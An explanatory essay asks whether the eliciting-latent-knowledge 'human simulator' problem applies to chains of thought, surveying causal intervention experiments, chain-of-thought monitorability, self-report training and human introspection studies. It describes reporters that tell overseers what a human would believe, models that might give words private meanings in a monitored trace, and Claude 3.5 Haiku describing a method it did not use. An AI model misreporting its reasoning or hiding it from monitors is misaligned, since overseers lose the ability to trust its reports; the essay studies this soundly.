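# Chains of thought and after-the-fact reports: does the human-simulator problem apply to reasoning written before the answer?

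## Background: reporters, chains of thought, and how each is trained

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to get a model to report what it has worked out about the world when the people asking cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name and its usual example. A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer and reads back while producing that answer. Reporters and traces both might let people learn what a model has worked out by reading plain words instead of examining its internals. They differ in when the words appear and in how developers train the system that produces them.

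### The SmartVault

The example is the SmartVault, a building with a diamond in it. An AI system runs its many sensors and actuators, because stopping a clever thief takes sequences of actions too complicated for the owners to work out. The system's central part is the predictor, a learned model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches through many action sequences. People judge the forecast footage (in practice another model learns to imitate their judgments), and the system carries out a plan whose forecast they like.

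People judge each plan by the camera footage and can't observe the diamond directly. Some plans lead to good footage because they protect the diamond. Others lead to equally good footage because somebody swaps the diamond for a fake, or because a robber tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is stolen. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat those too, and partly because it seems bad to have to keep adding sensors while the system searches for ways around them.

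But the predictor correctly forecast that the screen would keep showing a diamond after the theft. Its computation must take account of the tampering somewhere, since the tampering is what produces that footage. Information that the computation uses but the forecast does not show is the "latent knowledge" that the name refers to. "Knowledge" is a loose word here, and Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition. They rely on three informal signs: the question concerns something concrete in the world, some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks that thing, and the tracking is part of why the model predicts well. In the diamond example, there is little room for dispute about whether the model has this knowledge.

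Their remedy is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. It shares all of the predictor's computation and uses it to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the answer is no, the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

Training a reporter requires questions with known answers, but nobody has reliable answers for the plans that matter most, which are too intricate to follow. The obvious fallback is to train on easy cases. If a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering will be clumsy enough for people to spot, so they can label what happened. They can then hope that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when the plans get harder. This hope is reasonable because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and translating that into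 human terms may be the most natural way to answer.

To show how it could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which each depends on some of the others, so the hidden ones can be inferred from the observed ones. The predictor's net might have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and sets the human's variable to match, which gives what the human should believe. Another, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and reports what a person would conclude from them.

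Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the footage and actions, T(z) the direct translator's answer, and H(v) what a person would conclude from v. The human simulator's answer is H(v), and so are the training labels, because people made them by watching the footage. The training examples are easy cases that people get right, so T(z) = H(v) on all of them and both reporters score perfectly. The reporters give different answers only when v looks fine but the diamond is gone, and the training set has no such cases.

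If anything, the labels favour the human simulator. Whenever a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores well, while the direct translator gives the true answer and is penalised. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside, because the problem exists even with perfect labels. The two reporters then have the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), and nothing guarantees that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to lower the loss, will produce the direct translator.

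Training could well produce the human simulator instead. The same authors give an example set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the total count of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or glide. The direct translator has to store the whole cell pattern behind each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules people use to predict how objects behave, and those grow more slowly. Once the patterns are large enough, the human simulator can be the simpler program and also take less computation to run.

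Better labels may not fix the scheme. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with it on purpose, and then label the result, because that person would know about the tampering even if an onlooker were fooled. Training would then penalize a reporter that simulates the onlooker, but not one that draws the best possible inferences using human concepts. The latter would still miss an attack that exploited physics no human understands. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

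### The question comes last

An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* restates the problem without the vault. Given any model trained to minimise a loss, a solution must supply a modified model with the same inputs and outputs, except that "after producing all other outputs it can answer a question Q". The modified model should take about as much computation to train as the original, run about as fast, and do about as well at the original task when nobody asks it anything. Most importantly, it should never give an answer to Q that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer.

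The forecast is complete before anyone asks about the diamond, and it would have been the same with a direct translator attached, a human simulator, or no reporter at all. In the appendices' pseudocode, too, the reporter takes in a question and a sample of the predictor's internal state, but none of the functions that make the forecast takes in the reporter's answer. The owners may reject a plan because of that answer, but this happens outside the computation that made the forecast. The reporter's answer is therefore an after-the-fact report, meaning a statement that comes once the model's output is final and has no effect on that output.

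### How a language model writes a chain of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. One forward pass, a single run through the model's layers, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model samples one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again with the new token as part of the input. Five hundred tokens of output take five hundred passes. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper on training models to reason where no one can check the answer automatically, gives the standard formula in logarithms. Multiplied out, for a question x and output tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, it reads

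p(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of a token given all the earlier tokens, and the formula is the same for reasoning tokens and answer tokens.

If asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, then that 17 × 4 is 68, and finally that the total is 408. When it writes the total, the 340 and the 68 are in its input along with the 17 and the 24. Text is causally upstream of an answer when changing the text would change the answer, and these intermediate results could be upstream of the total.

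*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as a form of working memory. Its argument is based on the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier language models. In a transformer, results computed at one layer feed only the layers above it, for the current token and for later ones. To use a high layer's result at the bottom of the stack, the model has to write it out as a token and read it back in, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text. This applies to the standard design, but some models differ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which can run the same layers several times before it produces a token, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026).

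A reasoning model is specifically trained to write at length before answering. The same network generates the trace and then the answer, using the same sampling process. Their order is largely set by the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a template instructing the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and then its answer between another, and rewarded the model for following that format.

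Christiano and colleagues briefly considered a similar case. In an appendix on learned models that themselves search for good plans, they imagine a predictor with a "cognitive scratchspace", which could literally be pen and paper, and an inner model that chooses what to write there to improve the forecast. Latent knowledge could then arise in at least two places, the inner model and whatever procedure is carried out on the paper. They postponed this case, expecting that a solution would have to build on a solution for the simpler vault.

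### Where the habits of a trace come from

A trace gets much of its form from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released a family of models with all of the training data and code, so anyone can inspect the pretraining text. It contains up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, with a big collection of scientific PDFs. People wrote most text of this kind, and it contains many proofs, worked solutions and arguments. A model that has learned to continue it will tend to reason in a similar way. Korbak and colleagues call the result a strong "natural language prior", and they think it explains why models mostly use the trace much as people use language. They also point out that models don't have to use it this way, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private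 meanings.

Even at this stage, not all of the training text is written by people. Before any specialised training in reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues continue training on a further 100 billion tokens, in which they deliberately include thinking traces.

The model is next fine-tuned on examples, each made up of a question, a trace and an answer. Training raises the probability the model gives to each token of the trace and answer. For the main DeepSeek-R1 model, DeepSeek-AI collected thousands of starting examples in a conversational style that resembled human thinking. Developers now often have a stronger model write the examples. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes large teachers such as DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, supplying traces for students of 32 billion or fewer. The student learns to write out its reasoning by copying a teacher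 whose own habits came partly from people and partly from reinforcement learning.

Ratings add another pressure. People, or a model standing in for them, compare responses, a reward model learns to predict the verdicts, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. It matters a good deal whether the rater sees the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the whole response, including the trace. Its helpfulness ratings came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of responses four times, and the team kept 66,000 pairs. Older chat models write out their steps only because they are prompted to, and according to Korbak and colleagues, their traces are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else they write.

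Reinforcement learning on checkable problems works differently, because the reward comes from the final answer. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained without the fine-tuning examples. For each question, the model produced 16 outputs. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward for correctness plus an equally weighted one for format. Training then used each output's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 outputs follow the format and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct outputs get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes every token of a correct output more likely, in both the trace and the answer, and every token of a wrong output less likely.

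*Native Reasoning Models* says the procedure "reinforces any reasoning trace z that yields a correct answer". The procedure does not compare the trace with a reference trace or check whether it is true, or even relevant. Korbak and colleagues liken traces under this kind of training to a network's internal activations, because developers do not supervise them directly and training changes them according to how well they lead to a rewarded answer.

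Training raised R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs also grew much longer, and it began checking and revising its own steps. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls OpenAI seeing the first results of this sort in mid-2023 and describes them as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought".

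The traces of R1-Zero were also hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. For the main model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of the trace's words in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance as a result. That reward grades the trace, but only for its language. Other developers may go further, since process supervision (rewarding or penalising the reasoning steps) is an active line of research. The claim that nobody supervises the trace is therefore true of a common recipe but not of every model. Korbak and colleagues note that training a model to give polished final answers can also put indirect pressure on the trace, because some of the same weights produce both.

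These kinds of training are also interleaved. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline as fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning again on about 800,000 samples that included the model's best outputs so far, then more reinforcement learning with preference rewards mixed in. This makes it hard to tell which stage produced a given habit in the trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data all affect how far people can rely on reading a trace.

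In eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a reporter trained on human labels may learn to output what a human would believe instead of what the predictor internally represents as true. A chain of thought is written before the answer, the model computes the answer partly from it, and much of its training rewards only the answer. How much does the ELK problem still apply given these differences, and which parts of the chain of thought does the model need to compute the answer?

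## What it means for text to come causally before an answer

A reporter and a trace sit in different places in the computation, and a causal graph makes the difference easy to see. An arrow in such a graph means that changing the first item can change the second. In the ELK setup of Christiano and colleagues, the forecast and the report both draw on the predictor's internal state:

input → internal state → forecast

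internal state → report

No arrow runs from the report to the forecast. A chain of thought has a different graph:

input → trace → answer

input → answer

The direct path from input to answer exists because the question stays in the model's input while the model writes its answer. The model can therefore work out the answer from the question without using the trace.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, sort the possibilities into four graphs linking an instruction, a trace and an answer. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the trace, and the trace alone determines the answer. In a common cause, the instruction shapes both the trace and the answer, and the trace has no effect on the answer. In a full connection, the instruction shapes the trace, and both affect the answer. In isolation, neither the instruction nor the trace affects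 the answer, which comes directly from the question or from chance. ELK is a common cause, with the predictor's internal state in place of the instruction. A language model's design allows the full connection, but only an experiment can show whether the instruction and the trace both affect the answer in a given case.

Bao and colleagues treat the causal chain as the ideal. That seems too strict, since the direct path from the question to the answer is often harmless. For example, a trace might conclude that the god is Neptune, and the model would still have to look back at the question to see that Neptune is option C.

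### The sum over traces

The product formula for tokens gives a formula for the trace graph. Group the tokens into a trace c and an answer a, and the chance of getting both from question x is P(c | x) × P(a | x, c), as *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) sets out. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, then add up over every trace the model might have written:

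P(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(a | x, c), summing over all traces c.

The x in the last factor represents the direct path. If the answer depended only on the trace, that factor would simplify to P(a | c). If the trace had no effect on the answer, the factor would equal P(a | x) for every c, and the trace would drop out of the sum.

The formula alone does not establish causation, because it is an identity of probability theory and holds equally for a forecast and a report. Suppose that, given the same footage, the predictor settles half the time on an internal state in which an alarm rings and half the time on one in which it stays silent. The report then always matches the forecast, but only because that state causes both, so overwriting the report would not change the forecast.

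A trace and an answer have no hidden cause of this kind. The model writes the answer using only the question, the trace, and internal results that it computes from those same tokens. The random draw for each token is independent of the earlier draws. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, shows that in systems with independent noise, forcing a variable to some value gives the same distribution of outcomes as observing that value, once all the other direct causes of the outcome are fixed. So an experimenter can estimate P(a | x, c) by pasting in the trace c and running the model. This depends on the model writing from left to right, and models that draft all tokens in parallel need a separate analysis. Also, a pasted trace may be one the model would almost never write, and the model's behaviour on it may be a poor guide to its behaviour on its own traces.

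### Intervening on the trace

In the simplest experiment, the model writes a trace, the experimenter edits it, and the model answers from the edited version. Bao and colleagues replace the numbers in mathematical working with random digits. In logic problems, they turn the last third of the assertions into negative statements.

The experimenter has to decide whether to regenerate the text after the edit or keep it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a hint into the thinking section and letting the model continue from there, with 100 samples per question in each condition. Yu and colleagues likewise replace a single step and regenerate the later ones. Regenerating the later steps measures the edited step's whole effect on the answer, including its effect through those steps, while keeping them unchanged measures only its direct effect.

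The two can give completely different results. Suppose the trace for 17 × 24 ends with the line "340 + 68 = 408". If the experimenter changes the first 340 to 350 but leaves the last line alone, the model will probably still answer 408, because it can copy the total. If the model has to rewrite everything after the edit, it may well arrive at 418.

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) intervene inside the network instead. At one layer, they overwrite the internal activations at the trace's positions with activations from a run without a trace. They measure how far this lowers the log-probability of a reference answer, then repeat the procedure at an equal number of random positions outside the trace as a control. Their score is the trace drop minus the control drop, divided by the sum of the two, with a floor at zero. If the trace positions give a drop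 of 0.6 and the control positions 0.2, the score is 0.5. They call one minus the score "bypass".

A high bypass figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model didn't use the trace. The model may have used it at a lower layer and already copied the relevant information to other positions, in which case overwriting the trace positions at a higher layer has no effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a low score at one layer need not mean a complete bypass. Editing the words and rerunning the whole model avoids this problem, since every layer then works from the edited text.

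### Direct and text-carried influence

The same method can split the input's influence on the answer into direct and indirect effects. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients on it take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The direct effect is the change from giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at the level they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is the change from withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. These effects are hard to measure in patients because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. With a language model, the experimenter can run both inputs and swap the traces.

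*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) tests this by swapping reasoning traces between similar questions. One question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and its trace describes a sea god and a fire god who represent different things. Another version replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and its trace describes two sea gods with similar roles. The experimenter keeps the Vulcan question but inserts the Neptune trace. If the answer changes from no to yes, the trace affected the answer. Asking the Neptune question with the Vulcan trace tests the direct path from question to answer.

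Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, apply the split to hints. They put a sentence in front of a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and measure the probability of that answer. Write p(x, c) for this probability with the plain question and its own trace, x′ for the question with the hint, and c′ for the trace that the model writes after seeing the hint. Then:

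direct influence = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

text-carried influence = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Here are some invented values for the probability of the hinted answer.

| | Trace from the plain question | Trace from the hinted question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Hinted question | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The direct influence is 0.10 and the text-carried influence is 0.30, but the hint's total effect is 0.85. The remaining 0.45 appears only when the hint and the altered trace are both present. Pearl shows that the two parts add up to the total in linear systems, but not in general. The text-carried part also depends on which question the experimenter holds fixed. It is 0.30 with the plain question and 0.75 with the hinted one. Anyone who claims that the text carries a certain percentage of the influence therefore has to say how they split the total.

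Text can carry an influence without stating it. Zaman and Srivastava chose traces that did not mention the professor hint, but in the three small models they tested first, the part of the hint's effect that passed through the text was still above zero on every task.

### Four relations between a text and an answer

People who say that a trace "comes before" an answer may mean any of four things:

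- The text comes earlier.
- The model can read the text when it answers.
- Changing the text changes the answer.
- Changing the meaning of the text changes the answer, over and above any effect of its length or wording.

Each relation requires the one above it, but none follows from the one above it.

A text can be written before an answer without being available to the model that produces the answer. If the SmartVault's owners ran the reporter a second before the predictor's final output stage, the report would come before the forecast, but the forecast still would not depend on it. With a language model, the software might delete a first draft before asking for the final answer, so the model could not read the draft when answering.

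A model can also have text in its input without using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16 when it should be 13, then adds 13 to the other sides and gets the correct perimeter. They propose testing an assertion's relevance by replacing it with its logical negation. If the answer stays the same, the assertion was irrelevant.

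It is less obvious that text can affect an answer through something other than its meaning. Bao and colleagues cite one study in which longer reasoning steps improved accuracy without adding information, and another in which models solved algorithmic tasks with filler tokens in place of reasoning. Plausibly, each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Removing a row of dots might then lower the model's accuracy, while replacing the dots with dashes might have no effect. A reader could learn nothing about the answer from the dots, even though they would come causally before it.

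This affects how much an experiment can show. One of Zaman and Srivastava's tests replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and checks whether the answer changes. That removes the content and nearly all of the length together, so a changed answer doesn't show which of them mattered. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make a narrower edit by adding small random amounts to the numbers in a step, which leaves its grammar and structure unchanged. A paraphrase is a useful control because it does the opposite, changing the wording but keeping the meaning. If the answer changes when the numbers do but not when the step is paraphrased, that is good evidence that the meaning had the effect, which is what matters to someone reading the trace to learn about the model.

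### An invented example

This example and its probabilities are made up. Suppose a model has to work out how many seats people can use in a theatre with 23 rows of 18 seats, 57 of which are broken. The model writes in its trace that 23 × 18 = 414 and that it must now subtract 57. Given this trace, it answers 357 with probability 0.95. When an experimenter changes 414 to 424 and nothing else, the probability of 357 drops to 0.20.

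The other question asks for the atomic number of gold. The model writes in its trace that an atom of gold has 79 protons and that the atomic number is the number of protons. It then answers 79 with probability 0.97. The experimenter changes the 79 in the trace to 78, and the probability of the answer 79 falls only to 0.96.

Both traces come before their answers, and the model can read both. Anyone who relied on the edited text would give a different answer to either question. But the edit has an effect of 0.75 on the theatre question and 0.01 on the gold question. The theatre calculation is causally upstream of its answer, while the line about protons is a decorative step, because the model evidently recalls the number without it. Being upstream is a matter of degree, since an effect of 0.01 is not strictly zero, though with 100 samples in each condition a gap that small would be indistinguishable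 from chance.

The remaining 0.20 on the theatre question probably comes from the direct path, in which the model multiplies 23 by 18 again from the question. If most of the lost 0.75 went to 367, which is 424 − 57, the model was using the altered number in its subtraction. If it was spread over unrelated answers, the edit may have confused the model. Another check is to replace 414 with "four hundred and fourteen", which should leave the probability close to 0.95.

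The sum over traces shows how much the difference matters in ordinary use. Suppose that, without intervention, the model writes the correct number in 90% of its traces and the wrong one in the other 10%. Its chance of answering 357 is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875. With the same rate of errors in its traces on the gold question, its chance of answering 79 is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.969.

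A model's calculations do not always depend on the working it writes first. Bao and colleagues found that random digits in the working ruined GPT-3.5's multiplication but barely affected its addition.

### Hard cases

Many reasoning models write out their thinking, then a tidy solution, then the answer. The solution partly summarizes finished reasoning, so it is unclear whether it counts as an after-the-fact report. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, treat the thinking and the solution as separate variables. When DeepSeek-R1 added nine-digit numbers, random content in the thinking lowered its accuracy only from 0.996 to 0.994, while random content in the solution lowered it to 0.278. The solution therefore causally affected the final answer, even though it came after the thinking.

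The thinking may still have affected the answer. Fu and colleagues keep the solution fixed while they randomise the thinking, so they measure only its direct effect and exclude any influence it has through the solution. The thinking may also have reached the total already, in which case the solution is an after-the-fact report relative to that earlier total. We therefore need to specify what a piece of text is "upstream" of, because the same solution can be upstream of the last line and downstream of the point at which the model first worked out the result.

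A similar difficulty arises in conversations, where an explanation of one answer can influence the next. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, the model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That explanation could not have affected the sum, which was already in the conversation. But if the user then asks for 47 + 68 by the same method, the explanation is part of the model's input. It may lead the model to write out the carrying, and the new answer may depend on what it writes. The explanation would then come causally before the second answer, but it would still be an after-the-fact report on the first, and influencing the second would not make that report more accurate.

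The last case is a sentence that restates an earlier result. Suppose the theatre trace continues, "So there are 414 seats in all." Changing only this sentence or only the multiplication above it may have little effect, because the other still gives 414. An experimenter who edited one line at a time could wrongly conclude that neither line affects the answer, when the answer depends on the number appearing in at least one of them.

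As a partial remedy, Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after the step under test, so a later restatement cannot hide the effect of an earlier line. They also test each step twice, once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered. The intact version measures whether the model needs the step, and the altered version measures whether the step can lead the model to its original answer when the preceding steps no longer support it. The step's score is the average size of the two effects. If changing the restatement moved the probability of 357 by 0.02 in the intact trace and by 0.60 in the altered one, its score would be 0.31. The separate effects are more informative than the average because they show that the model can use the restatement but does not need it.

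Not every restatement or check is usable in this way. Zhao and colleagues show two traces in which the model checks its own work correctly. After the researchers altered the earlier numbers, the model followed the check in one trace and recovered the right answer, but in the other it gave the wrong answer even though the correct check was still in its input.

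## Explaining afterwards and writing while working, in models and in people

A sentence such as "6 + 9 is 15, so carry the 1" can be a step in doing a sum or an explanation of a finished one. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, raises this doubt about the model's written reasoning, which might show the steps it took or might be a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, the explanation clearly came afterwards, and researchers could compare it with a partial map of the computation.

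### How the model added 36 and 59

The researchers asked for the sum in one word, and the model answered 95. They traced this answer back through the network's features, which are internal patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. Two groups of features worked in parallel. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other calculated only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. Later features combined the two results to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

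Causal evidence supports the last-digit part. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model filled in the year of a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The model's account, in which it carried the 1, is partly right, since 6 and 9 did determine the last digit. But it leaves out the rough estimate, and the researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying. Their maps leave out some of the computation, so the model could have carried the 1 in a part they didn't map.

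They attribute this to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to add through whatever internal changes improved its predictions, and learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. This is why the reply resembles a human simulator's. A person who saw only the question and the answer, and had to guess the method, would also describe carrying the 1.

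The resemblance is limited. In the SmartVault, the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the reporter doesn't pass this on. It's much less clear that Claude had any knowledge of its own method to pass on. The features carried out the addition, but there may have been no further feature that represented how they did it, in which case a direct translator would have had nothing to translate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of language models, notes that models can sound confident when explaining computations they have not learned to analyse. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, arguing that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. That now looks too strong as a general claim, given what training can do.

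### The same steps, written first

Long multiplication is a contrasting case. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a man who can only add single digits and carry, but who has a scratchpad. To multiply 34 by 27, he works out partial products by repeated addition, writes them down, and adds them with the right shifts. In the usual school layout, these are 34 × 7 = 238 and 34 × 20 = 680, which sum to 918. He holds only one small step in his head at a time, so once he has moved on, the 238 exists only on the scratchpad. If somebody changes it to 248 before he adds the partial products, he will get 928. But if he describes his partial products to a friend after finishing, altering that description can't change the 918.

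A model that writes 238 and 680 before it writes 918 is in the same position as the man, provided that it really uses the numbers. Some indirect evidence suggests that making a model write out a procedure changes how it calculates. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from the length of the numbers it adds. On plain addition, the formula worked for two models but failed completely for Gemini Pro, possibly because Pro used different methods for different lengths. The researchers then told the models to split each number into digits, follow a fixed procedure and output every intermediate result. They avoided the word "addition" to discourage any method the models had already learned. This time the formula fitted all three models. The written procedure had probably replaced whatever method Pro used before, although the researchers did not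 alter a step to see whether the total changed.

### Training a model to report on itself

The explanation about carrying came from a model that nobody had trained to describe its own workings. Researchers have since trained models to do this, and some of the results are much better.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) probably has the most persuasive numbers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly assigned weights, where a weight is how much an attribute of an option counts towards choosing it. They then asked the models how heavily each attribute had counted, in a separate conversation where the models couldn't see their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50. The models couldn't have worked out the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and the original models' guesses showed almost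 no correlation (0.10 and −0.01). Further training on examples of accurate self-report raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on kinds of decision that the examples did not cover.

The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The researchers had the models choose on behalf of new characters, for instance which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and used 100 choices per character to estimate how much weight the models gave each attribute. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. A correlation of 0.71 means that the reports account for about half of the variation in the estimated weights.

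It is still unclear what kind of self-knowledge this is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning could have stored facts about the model's preferences, which the model looks up when asked. Similarly, a person can know that they always pick the cheaper wine without observing themselves pick it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore counts a self-report as introspection only if it matches what the model does and arises from the process it describes. To test the second condition, the paper proposes looking inside the network for mechanisms that the task and the report share. In one training run, the match between report and behaviour rose sharply, to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report on itself.

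Two other results bear more directly on the worry about human simulators. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to give explanations that match the results of interpretability experiments on them, and found evidence that the models use access to their own mechanisms that an outsider lacks. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), the training targets for the explanations stayed fixed while the model's behaviour drifted. The explanations followed the behaviour and ended up describing it better than the targets did, whereas a reporter that had only learned to reproduce its labels would have kept matching the targets. This is encouraging, but in all of these studies the experimenters could measure what the models reported, and ELK is about questions where they can't.

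### People explaining their choices

Psychologists made a version of this argument decades earlier. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a stall in a shop where 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

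Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions from a general theory of why people choose one thing over another. A stocking's knit or sheerness sounds like a reason to like it, unlike its place on a table. If they are right, an outsider with the same theory should give the same answers. They report an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated the woman on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. The experimenters asked other people, who never saw the file, how such a fact would affect their ratings.

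The two groups' answers correlated with each other at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about the woman's intelligence, where common opinion about what ought to count is fairly sound. Participants' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. On the other three qualities, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did no better. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the exact values are unreliable. Still, the pattern is what a human simulator would produce, because the reports were accurate only where an onlooker's guesses would be.

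The stockings study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say their studies can't rule out that people could report accurately in some conditions, such as with coaching or when interrupted mid-thought. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision process, and that failing to notice a cause is different from failing to observe the process itself. This objection seems right about the shoppers, but it would not defend Claude's account of its sum, because Claude was asked about the process itself and described it wrongly.

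### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that psychologists had failed to distinguish between very different kinds of report. People give concurrent reports by thinking aloud during a task, and retrospective reports by saying afterwards what was on their mind. In their model, people can voice whatever they are currently attending to, which is held in short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer it, possibly wrongly. For example, a shopper who never thought about the order of the stockings has no memory of it to consult.

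The model gives conditions under which thinking aloud should be reliable:

- The person reports thoughts they are having anyway, and does not describe or explain them for a listener.
- The thoughts are already in words, or are easy to put into words.
- The steps are not so practised that they have become automatic, since automatic steps never reach attention.
- The task leaves enough spare capacity to talk. Under heavy load, people tend to fall silent or leave things out.

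On this account, a retrospective report can also be informative if people are asked for specific memories immediately after the task. Much of the evidence that Nisbett and Wilson collected does not meet this standard, because people were questioned late or were asked to compare themselves with participants in a condition they had never seen.

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give the example of someone thinking aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 mentally, who might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". These fragments make sense to anyone who works through the multiplication: 6 × 4 is 24, so carry the 2; 6 × 2 plus 2 is 14; that makes 144; and 30 × 24 is 720. Nobody would explain the method to a child that way. When people are asked to explain, they put their thoughts in an order that others can follow, and may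 switch to a more methodical strategy because it is easier to describe.

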